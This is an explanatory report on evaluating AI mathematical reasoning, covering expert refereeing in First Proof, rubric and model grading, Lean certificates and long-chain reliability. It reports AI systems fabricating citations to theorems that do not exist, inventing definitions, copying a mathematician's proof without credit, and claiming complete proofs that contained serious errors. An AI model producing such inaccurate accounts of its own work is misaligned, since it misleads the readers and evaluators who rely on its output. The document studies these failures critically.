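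Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it, since the organisers had replaced the systems' names with those of animals. The referees recommended one of four verdicts, as a journal might, and the editors combined their reports into a single decision:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreements were about style.
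- **Minor revisions:** there were a few errors that could readily be corrected.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy might work, but fixing it would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** there was no clear way to save the strategy.

A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. When a proof had a mathematical gap, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a competent specialist to fix it without checking the correction themselves. If so, the gap counted as minor.

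| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No output | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
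| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passed** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, five of them as essentially flawless. Seven problems had at least one passing solution. No system made substantial progress on problem 4.

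Published accounts disagree about ProofCouncil's total. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave it as "six or seven", while 王 gave six. The editors' decisions show that six of its answers passed refereeing. ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. The editors thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have solved it, since its underlying model did, and ProofCouncil had matched or beaten that model on every other problem. First Proof's October announcement describes ProofCouncil's score of nine as two more than in June, which implicitly counts problem 6 as a seventh pass.

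The harnesses gave mixed value for money. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost less than the UCLA harness and passed two problems that no other system did. One was problem 5, which asks whether a certain random equation can settle into more than one long-run state. The mathematicians who set it needed four to five weeks and a team with complementary expertise to solve it. ProofCouncil found a different proof for $313, with a somewhat stronger intermediate result than theirs, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Technical trouble corrupted parts of Momus's run, so its single pass probably understates what it could do.

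The June results also include failed proofs that short-answer marking would have missed. Problems 1, 5, 7 and 8 are each, in effect, yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro appears to have reached the right conclusion on all four, enough for full marks if only the answers counted, but the referees passed only two of its proofs. On problem 5, it claimed a complete proof that contained a serious error, and on problem 8 it left out the most important step. Four questions are very few, and a system can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, which is why FrontierMath uses questions whose answers are harder to guess. Even so, a test that marks only the conclusion cannot detect a wrong proof of a true statement.

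According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that on some of the problems the models failed to solve, they never found one clever idea that the human solution used, and on others they had the right approach but could not complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suspected that the methods for the unsolved problems were further from anything in the published literature. She did not think these problems were necessarily harder.

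### October 2026: separate scores

For the third batch, First Proof raised the limit on human proofs from eight to 12 pages and tested five systems, again with one attempt per problem and no human input. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately instead of choosing one of four verdicts. A wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero for correctness.

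A solution passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. By this rule, *From Solvers to Research* counts nine passes for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Siege and none for Humanize, the open-weight entrant. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

ProofCouncil now drew on GPT-6 Astra and several other models. It solved two more problems than Astra alone, but cost $1,888 instead of $36. First Proof warns that costs like this could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. But prices had also fallen since June, when ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost more than three times as much as Astra and solved five problems instead of seven.

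That improvement is probably real but hard to measure. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the marking changed. With only ten problems, a difference of two could easily come from the choice of problems. The longer proofs may have made the October batch harder, in which case the true improvement was larger.

The citation and exposition scores were much lower than the correctness scores. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Four of ProofCouncil's solutions received full marks for exposition, but about a third had negative average scores.

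ProofCouncil had nine correct solutions and seven with adequate citations, so six or seven had both. Astra had between one and four with both. These numbers would fall further if solutions also had to be well written. Astra had recently solved the last open problem in FrontierMath's hardest group, but experts would fully accept its proofs for fewer than half of the problems in this test.

### What the referees kept finding

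The June reports are the most detailed, and they show the same few faults across systems and fields.

The most common complaint about the mathematics was that the AI systems wrote out the easy parts at length and hurried through the hard ones. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 8 was generally clear, but it spent a long time on easy material and covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph. That paragraph appealed to standard arguments, which the referees said were insufficient. Some other solutions spent pages on trivial facts or included proofs that no mathematician would bother to write down.

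This habit makes a weak proof harder to spot. Readers tend to take detail as a sign of care throughout, and human authors often do write most carefully at the hardest steps. The length of an AI system's explanation seems to be a much poorer guide to which steps are hard.

Another fault was citing a paper for something it did not contain. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro needed a result about maps between four-dimensional boxes. It quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and credited it to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. This made the rest of the proof trivial, but Guth's paper contains no such statement. On problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in the generality the problem needed.

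Both of these are easy for an expert to catch. The error in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 5 was subtler. The argument needed a property to hold at every starting point and cited a result as if it guaranteed this. The result covers only *almost* every point, which allows exceptions as long as they have zero probability. Getting from "almost every" to "every" was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues noted that a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake.

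Some false citations are for claims that are probably true. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 cited two sources for a key fact. One proved it only in a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was likely true but would take substantial work to prove, and they spent a lot of time discussing how a proof might go. They debated between major revisions and rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

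Uncredited borrowing was even more widespread. Referees flagged missing or faulty references in at least 11 of the 17 solutions that passed in June. The worst case was Problem 2, set by Richard Schwartz, who had recently solved a famous conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. The problem was a variant with different kinds of maps, and all three systems that solved it adapted his published proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line, even copying its invented terms and the letters in its diagrams, but never cited it. The UCLA harness cited older papers on the subject but not his, an omission that one referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found "pretty shocking". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited his paper, but only as background to the half of the proof that relied on it less.

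All three solutions passed, although Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. They had told referees never to rate a correct, comprehensible solution below minor revisions, "however bad the exposition or citations". In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, a participant, described a stricter plan that required proofs to get their citations right. The UCLA harness's correct solution to problem 7 also passed, although the referees agreed that it fell short of publication standards. A pass in June was therefore a judgement about correctness, and some passing solutions would have failed at a journal.

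By October, First Proof found that the best systems cited the literature much better than before, although most of Astra's solutions still fell short.

### Whether exposition and citation count as reasoning

One objection is that a valid proof stays valid even if it is badly written and credits nobody, and Lean would accept it either way. If OpenAI's claim is about reasoning, perhaps only the correctness scores matter, and systems that solve nine out of ten problems have largely met the standard.

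The objection is right that some of the faults don't show that a system reasons poorly. A referee complained that Momus had written that something "structurally mandates" an inequality, which is ugly wording but harmless. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 misleadingly summarized its own strategy, but a referee who noticed this still rated the solution essentially flawless because no step depended on the summary.

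It fails for citations that a proof depends on. When ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that did not exist, it was asserting a premise, and that premise was the whole problem. Checking that a source proves what the argument needs is as much a part of reasoning as checking a line of algebra. Referees already count this kind of fault under correctness, so they would still count it if First Proof dropped the attribution score.

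Exposition matters because the referees have to establish correctness by reading. The organisers grade it partly because they found in February that they could hardly check some solutions. They also wanted to know how useful the systems would be to working mathematicians, so they modelled the June grading on journal review. Their June report gives several examples of poor exposition. The solutions to problem 2 had no diagrams, which mathematicians in that field need to judge whether a construction works. Only a few specialists could understand ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10 as it stood, and a referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it. One referee found all the claims in a solution to problem 6 correct but said its technical arguments were so tangled and unmotivated that it was quite difficult to check line by line.

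When a proof is badly written, the referee can't tell whether a missing step was simply left out or is a real gap in the argument. The proof may be correct, but nobody can responsibly say so. Readers have to do the work of finding out, and AI systems can now produce proofs much faster than people can read them. *From Solvers to Research* makes a similar point about the negative marks in October, which make the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation.

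Lean could take over some of this checking, which would make poor exposition matter less for establishing correctness. Exposition would still matter to mathematicians who wanted to use the idea elsewhere. All three referees accepted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 6 as correct, but one described it as following the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", which would probably make it less useful to someone trying to prove another theorem.

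Giving credit is the hardest kind of attribution to count as reasoning, because Schwartz's ideas work equally well with or without his name. But evaluators need to know where an idea came from to judge what a correct proof shows about the system that wrote it. Schwartz spent about four years, off and on, solving the original conjecture. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his solution could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years. He also wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed".

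The systems recognised that a paper was relevant and translated its proof into a new setting. This is a real research skill that mathematicians use constantly, but it is easier than finding the central idea, and the correctness score is the same for both. A reader who did not know Schwartz's paper could have credited the systems with four years of his work. The checking behind the attribution score prevents evaluators from overestimating how much reasoning a system has done, although the score itself doesn't measure reasoning.

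The June test produced no human scores for clarity or citation to compare with the systems' scores. The organisers had human solutions refereed separately before the test, and let their authors revise them, but did not mix them anonymously with the AI solutions. This matters because mathematicians also write obscure papers and overlook earlier work. In the June report's one direct comparison, the referees thought ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 1 was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one, although they called its missing citations "rather egregious".

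## Rubrics, model graders and proof checkers in place of experts

In June, First Proof needed thirty specialists for two days to judge 39 solutions. Few evaluators can arrange that for every new model, and AI-written proofs now arrive in much larger numbers. The Ramanujan Challenge, a contest on ten research-level problems in number theory, drew 228 submissions in July and August 2026. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the submissions contained 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code.

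Most tests therefore use cheaper methods than expert grading. Software can compare a final answer with an answer key. A language model can mark an answer item by item against a rubric, an expert-written list of points that the answer must contain. A model can also grade a whole argument without a rubric, and the proof checker Lean can check a formal version of the argument.

### How marking errors change a score

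Any marker can fail correct work or pass incorrect work. Let *s* be the share of a system's answers that are really correct. The false-fail rate *m* is the share of correct answers that the marker fails, and the false-pass rate *f* is the share of incorrect answers that it passes. Then:

observed pass rate = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs and 200 of them are correct, so *s* = 0.2. A grader that rejects 5% of correct proofs (*m* = 0.05) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2) will pass 190 of the correct proofs and 160 of the 800 wrong ones. The measured pass rate is 35% when the true rate is 20%, and only 54% of the proofs that pass are correct.

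The same grader's errors distort the results much less when the system is stronger. If 800 of the 1,000 proofs are correct, the grader passes 760 of them and 40 of the 200 wrong ones. The reported rate is then 80%, which matches the true rate, and 95% of the passed proofs are correct. False passes distort the results most when most of the proofs are wrong, as is usual on a new and difficult test, while false fails matter more once systems improve.

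An evaluator who knows both error rates can calculate *s* = (observed − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*). But to find those rates, experts have to mark a sample of the passes and a sample of the fails. The correction also applies only to the total, so it doesn't show which 160 of the 350 passes are false.

### Final answers

Marking only final answers can catch a wrong conclusion but not faulty reasoning behind a correct one. In 2025 this seemed to hide a serious weakness. Several models were doing well in competitions that ask only for a number. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts mark models' full proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and every other model tested earned less than 5%.

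That result is out of date. On the 2026 olympiad, a team of agents built on the model Apodex 1.1 earned 26.5 of the 42 marks, and a single agent earned 16, according to the developer's report, *Apodex 1.1* (2026). Apodex 1.1 was not the strongest system of its time, since it trailed Claude Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam. At research level, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 as 98%, and First Proof's referees accepted seven of the model's ten proofs as correct. Models still do worse on proofs than on answers, but the gap is far smaller than in 2025.

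A newer benchmark appears to show a wider gap. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could prove 398 theorems from 2026 papers in theoretical computer science. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an accepted proof for only 23.6% of them after five runs, which the paper contrasts with the models' high published scores on final-answer mathematics. But the theorems are probably also much harder than the final-answer questions, so a fair comparison would require an answer and a proof for the same problems.

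Final-answer marking can also mark correct work wrong, sometimes on a large scale. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight *P*. One model answered *P*/(3√6), and the answer key gave √6*P*/18. The two are equal, but the marking software compared their form and gave no credit.

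On the three benchmarks that drew their questions from public sources, the reviewers blamed the model in only four of 152 cases and attributed the rest to marking errors or faults in the questions and answer keys. On one of these benchmarks, PRISM-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.0% to 94.6% after the team removed 26 flawed questions out of 100 and replaced the marking software with a model grader. Even if all the original passes were on the 74 remaining questions, the software must have rejected about four in five of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers.

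The review was also biased, because on most of the benchmarks the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. There, they could find correct answers that had been marked wrong, but they would have missed answers that should not have passed, such as a right number from a faulty derivation.

### Rubrics

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to grade more than the final answer. The test has an Olympiad part with short answers and a Research part with open-ended questions in physics, chemistry and biology. For the Research part, 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote problems like those they meet in their own projects. Each problem should take at least three to five hours. OpenAI published 60 of these questions and kept the others private to watch for contamination.

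Every Research question has a rubric worth ten points, and an answer needs seven to pass. Many of the points are for intermediate steps. In a chemistry question about a two-stage method of making a polymer that conducts electricity, for example, one point is for explaining why a certain electron orbital in the polymer has such low energy. An answer earns half of that point for attributing the low energy to the carbonyl groups, which pull electrons towards themselves, and the other half for naming both ways they do so.

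GPT-5 grades each answer. It receives the question, the answer and the rubric, explains its decision on each item and adds up the points. An answer with full marks on six of the chemistry question's ten items and half marks on two others gets seven points and passes. If GPT-5 gives it half a point less, it fails.

OpenAI instructs GPT-5 to follow the rubric even where the rubric appears to be wrong. This makes the marking more consistent, but an answer can't earn points for a valid approach that the question's writer did not foresee, or lose points for a false statement that no rubric item covers.

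A pass mark of seven out of ten can also let an invalid proof through. Suppose the tile puzzle's rubric gives one point for the answer 29, six for the sums from 30 to 35, one for extending them to every larger number, and two for showing that 29 is impossible. A solver who claims that 29 is impossible because it is prime loses only the last two points and passes with eight. First Proof's referees repeatedly saw proofs that were careful in the routine parts and weak at the crucial step. A rubric's writer can make the crucial step compulsory, but only if they know in advance which step that will be.

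The first scores on the Research questions were low. GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-5 tied for first place at 25%, although GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad part. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* lists 18% for Claude Opus 4.5, 16% for Grok 4 and less than 1% for GPT-4o. By August 2026, *Apodex 1.1* reported 33.9% for GPT-5.5, 55.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and, for Apodex 1.1 itself, 55.0% with one agent and 63.3% with a team.

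The rise is large, but the order of the models is hard to interpret because their harnesses differ. OpenAI ran the first tests without web browsing. *Apodex 1.1 mini* reports that its developers blocked websites that host benchmark answers, a precaution needed only if the system could go online. The questions and rubrics had also been public for months.

Apodex's results show that a small change in scores can produce a large change in the pass rate. Moving from one agent to a team raised the pass rate by 8.3 percentage points, equivalent to five more questions out of 60, while the average score rose only from 6.7 points to 6.9. A slightly more generous grader could produce the same apparent gain with no change in the answers.

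Wang and colleagues state that GPT-5's marks did not differ meaningfully from human marks, but they give no agreement rate. Their guidelines let the two marks differ by up to half a point, which is enough to change the result for an answer that scores near seven. They also had no human specialists take the test, so nobody knows what score a good researcher would get.

### Model graders compared with mathematicians

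Without such a point-by-point list, model graders have to judge for themselves whether an argument works. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs, about three quarters of an hour each. Seven models then marked the same proofs using a guide that described what each score meant. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed for a minor omission.

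| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed (*f*) | Sound proofs failed (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The last two false-fail rates follow from the formula above.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', only 4.5 points higher, but it disagreed with them on about 21% of the proofs. It wrongly passed 13% of all the proofs and wrongly failed 8%, so its errors mostly cancelled out in the pass rate. Comparing only the pass rates would have made it look like a much better grader than it was.

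All three false-pass rates are well above the 20% in the worked example. If GPT-5.2 Pro made errors at the same rates on a test where a fifth of the proofs were correct, it would pass 49% of them, and only about 38% of those it passed would be correct.

The graders had particular trouble with the structure of an argument. In one algebra problem, a model had to show that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged, but its proof assumed this. The human expert noticed the circularity and gave the proof half marks. All seven model graders missed it, so combining their grades would not have caught the mistake.

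In graph theory, an expert gave half marks to a proof because it never used the required assumption that the graph was connected. GPT-5.2 Pro gave the same proof 0.75 and criticised it only for being unfinished. Model graders were too generous in combinatorics, where Llama's marks were 0.36 too high on average, and some were too harsh in complex analysis, where they required proofs to spell out routine steps that experts accepted without explanation.

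These graders are now old, and the problems came from textbooks and exams. The Ramanujan Challenge offers evidence from newer models and harder mathematics. Sorani and colleagues built a pipeline to help models grade the submissions. It works in four steps:

1. Scripts run the submitted code and record whether it works.
2. A model summarises the written proof and lists its problems, and does the same separately for the code.
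3. A model compares the two summaries and lists any conflicts.
4. A grader uses all this to judge the proof and the code as correct, partial or having major issues.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each graded 137 submissions with and without the pipeline. On code, their agreement with the human verdicts rose from 54.2% without it to 63.3% with it. A grader that answered "partial" every time would also have scored 54.2%. On written proofs, agreement fell slightly, from 66.2% to 63.3%. Sonnet did best, at 73.7% without the pipeline.

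The graders were stricter on written proofs with the pipeline. Sorani and colleagues report that false passes fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts. The human reviewers had found 83 of the 137 proofs incomplete or wrong, so *f*, the share of these flawed proofs that the graders passed, fell from about 12% to 8%. Meanwhile *m*, the share of correct proofs that they failed, rose from 28.4% to 35.8%. The passes became slightly more trustworthy, with 84% of them correct instead of 80%. But the pass rate fell from 35% to 30%, further below the 39% of proofs that the reviewers judged correct.

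These error rates, with few false passes and many false fails, are almost the reverse of QEDBench's. The tests differ too much to show whether newer models have become stricter or whether research-level proofs make graders more cautious. The human verdicts were not fully independent of the models. One person reviewed each part of a submission, using AI summaries and help from OpenAI's Codex, which may have drawn some verdicts towards the models' own.

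TCSAlgBench relies on model grading for its headline scores. GPT-5.5 grades each proof three times, and the proof passes if at least two of the grades are passes. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but that result would not be very surprising even if a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong. The check also gives no evidence about how often the grader rejects correct proofs.

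The grader must be particularly reliable for the benchmark's five-run score, which counts a theorem as proved if any of the five attempts passes. If *f* = 0.2 and the grader's errors were independent, a system that submitted five wrong proofs of the same theorem would have a 67% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### What a Lean certificate settles

Lean comes close to eliminating false passes, but only on correctness. Put as questions to a referee, the five functions of refereeing in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* are:

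| Question | Does Lean answer it? |
|---|---|
| **Correctness:** is the argument free of gaps? | Yes |
| **Fidelity:** does it prove what it is supposed to prove? | Partly. Lean confirms that a formal statement follows, but people must decide whether that statement has the intended meaning. |
| **Significance:** is the result new and important? | No |
| **Understanding:** can other mathematicians read, check and use it? | No |
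| **Credit:** who should get the jobs, grants and prizes? | No |

Proof checkers can verify a proof released without a prose explanation of its argument. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library, certified both the statement and the proof.

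This settled correctness, and it also settled fidelity because Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis that experts had put in Lean's library long before. Significance was never in doubt. But Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and nobody had written out a complete proof for human readers. Within a week, others had cut the Lean version to 112,827 lines. An early guide for mathematicians was 265 pages long and still took for granted thirteen assumptions that the central inequality depended on.

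A benchmark that accepted Lean certificates would have given this proof full marks on the first day, but First Proof's referees would have had no human-readable proof to review. OpenAI wrote of arguments that survive expert scrutiny, but did not say whether it meant passing a formal proof checker or satisfying human referees.

Lean is less informative when a proof fails. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui describes submitting a sixty-page proof that no 3×3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not look for a mistake, but thought there very probably was one and advised Fukui to try Lean.

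The proof relied on certain polynomials not being perfect squares, which is not enough to show that their values are never square numbers. For instance, *t*² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, but at *t* = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. To complete the formal version, Fukui had to add the missing claim as an assumption. Lean then confirmed that the theorem holds if the assumption does. Fukui still had to work out that the manuscript never proved the assumption, and whether it is true remains open.

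A Lean file can also run without errors and still contain gaps, because users can add their own axioms or mark a missing proof with a placeholder. In the Ramanujan Challenge, reviewers accepted none of the code that relied on these devices, compared with 58% of the code in other Lean submissions. Software can list every axiom and placeholder in minutes.

The larger problem is that many sound proofs never get a certificate. The Ramanujan reviewers judged 54 written proofs correct but accepted the code in only 25 submissions, all of which used Lean. Had the organisers required a complete Lean proof, they would have failed at least 29 of the 54, even though they had told entrants that they valued formal proof most. An evaluator also needs formal versions of the questions. Yang and colleagues produced provisional ones for 221 of their 398 theorems, and so far only software and other models have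 screened them. Lean also cannot check whether an experiment measured what it was meant to.

### How reliable human referees are

All these comparisons treat the human verdict as the truth, but Fukui's history of refereeing gives reasons to doubt it. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. In interviews, editors of leading mathematics journals said they first judge a paper's importance from quick opinions. Checking for errors comes later, takes a long time and does not guarantee that the paper is correct.

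Some well-known cases support this. Vladimir Voevodsky found that a key lemma in one of his important papers was false, years after its publication. He thought such errors survive because nobody checks a trusted author's difficult technical arguments in detail. A panel of referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computations. Hales and others finished a computer-checked version in 2014.

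Referees sometimes find deep errors. While refereeing Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Nick Katz asked questions that exposed a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. But few proofs are as important as this one or have such expert referees.

These cases aren't enough to calculate an error rate for referees. Benedikt Löwe has shown that even agreement between referees cannot establish whether they judge correctness reliably. Two referees may miss the same gap, as the seven model graders did. So researchers have measured false-pass rates for model graders, but have no comparable figures for the people they are meant to replace.

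Benchmarks do provide some data on how often experts make mistakes in a related task, writing questions and answer keys. Specialists wrote the 50 questions of CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory. After Ansari and colleagues had other physicists review the test, 29 questions were repaired and another was dropped.

Human mistakes would also distort the measured error rates of model graders. If QEDBench's experts wrongly failed one sound proof in twenty and made no other errors, some of GPT-5.2 Pro's apparent false passes would actually be correct passes. Its real false-pass rate would then be about 31% rather than the measured 38%.

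## Long chains of reasoning

A system has more chances to make a mistake in a longer argument, and First Proof's referees failed some long proofs over a single bad step. OpenAI listed long chains of reasoning first among the abilities that benchmarks can fail to measure.

The length of a chain is the number of steps that depend on one another, so a mistake in one can spoil later ones. The tile puzzle has a short chain because a solver can work out the sums from 30 to 35 in any order, then add packs of 6 to reach the larger totals. The program that tries every total up to 1,000 does far more work, but it can also check the totals in any order, so its chain is no longer than the proof's.

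The length of a text is a poor measure of the length of its reasoning chain. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) examines how much each step of a model's written reasoning affected its answers to short word problems and logic puzzles. The final steps, which made up at most 30% of the reasoning, contributed almost nothing, and in one model they interfered with the right answer.

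Hours of work can also be a misleading measure of how many reasoning steps a problem requires. A mathematician may spend a month on one difficult step, looking for an idea that takes one line to write down.

### The compounding model

If a system gets each step right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a chain of 100 steps correctly 37% of the time. If it catches and corrects 90% of its errors, its reliability rises to 99.9% per step, and it completes the chain correctly 90% of the time.

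| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest chain that a system can complete with probability *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A system that is 99% reliable on each step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, this tenfold improvement would look like a gain of less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short questions can make progress look slower than it is. If so, benchmarks that don't test long chains of reasoning may underrate new systems as easily as they overrate them.

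The model assumes that every step is equally reliable and that errors are independent, which is rarely true of research. Suppose a system makes no mistakes on nine projects out of ten but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth because it has misunderstood the subject. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, but it completes about 90% of 100-step projects, not the 37% the model predicts.

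Steps also differ in difficulty. A system with a 99.9% chance of getting each of 99 steps right and a 40% chance on one hard step has a 36% chance of solving the whole problem. That is almost the same as a system with a 99% chance on each of 100 steps. A benchmark that scores only whole problems would give the two systems nearly the same score, even though the first lacks an idea needed for the hard step and the second makes occasional errors at any step.

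A checker may also miss the same errors as the system it checks. If a second checker independently caught 90% of the errors that got past the first, the success rate over 100 steps would rise from 90% to 99%, but a second checker that missed the same errors as the first would add nothing. In QEDBench, all seven model graders missed the same circular argument.

### Experiments that vary the length

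Sinha and colleagues tested whether models stay equally reliable throughout a long task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the steps did not get harder.

When the models had to answer without reasoning first, most of them got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

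The models also became less reliable as a run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of errors. Language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, which may explain why errors lead to more errors.

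Models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The researchers noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers as they reasoned. That protected them here, but research often requires a system to go back and find where it went wrong.

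The researchers then gave each model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The compounding formula gives the values in the last column.

| Model | Steps completed | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

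GPT-5 would have scored 99.99% on a test of single steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored 99.8%, but GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long.

These models are from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how today's systems would do. The task is also an imperfect test of long chains, because a solver can add the numbers in any order or split the list into parts. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

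A newer experiment, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), used more realistic tasks. It tested 19 models on routine jobs that involve sending requests to web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a sensor reading. The researchers work for Postman, which sells software for this kind of work. The models attempted the subtasks both singly and in chains of up to 20.

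The models passed 93% of the single subtasks. They passed 61% of the eleven 20-subtask chains, or 74% excluding the two chains that no model ever passed. If subtasks failed independently, the models would have passed only 41% of the other nine.

Lenient marking explains part of this difference. The grader checks only the last subtask and any earlier ones that later work depends on. Few subtasks depend on others, so the 20-subtask chains had far fewer than 20 dependent steps. Successful runs of these chains took a median of 14 actions, so the models evidently skipped some subtasks.

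In 169 of the 219 failed runs on the nine chains, the model did all the required work and got only the form of the final answer wrong. Two of the chains accounted for 167 of those runs. The failures therefore seem to reflect a few awkward tasks more than a steady loss of reliability as chains get longer.

The models differed much more in consistency than in best performance. Given five attempts at each task, every model passed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. A researcher who builds on a result needs it to be right the first time, unless they can easily tell good attempts from bad ones.

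### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, is probably the best-known argument that models can't sustain long reasoning. The team tested pairs of models, one trained to reason at length and one not, on puzzles that can be made larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

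The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Both types scored zero on large puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues concluded that both types had the same fundamental limitations.

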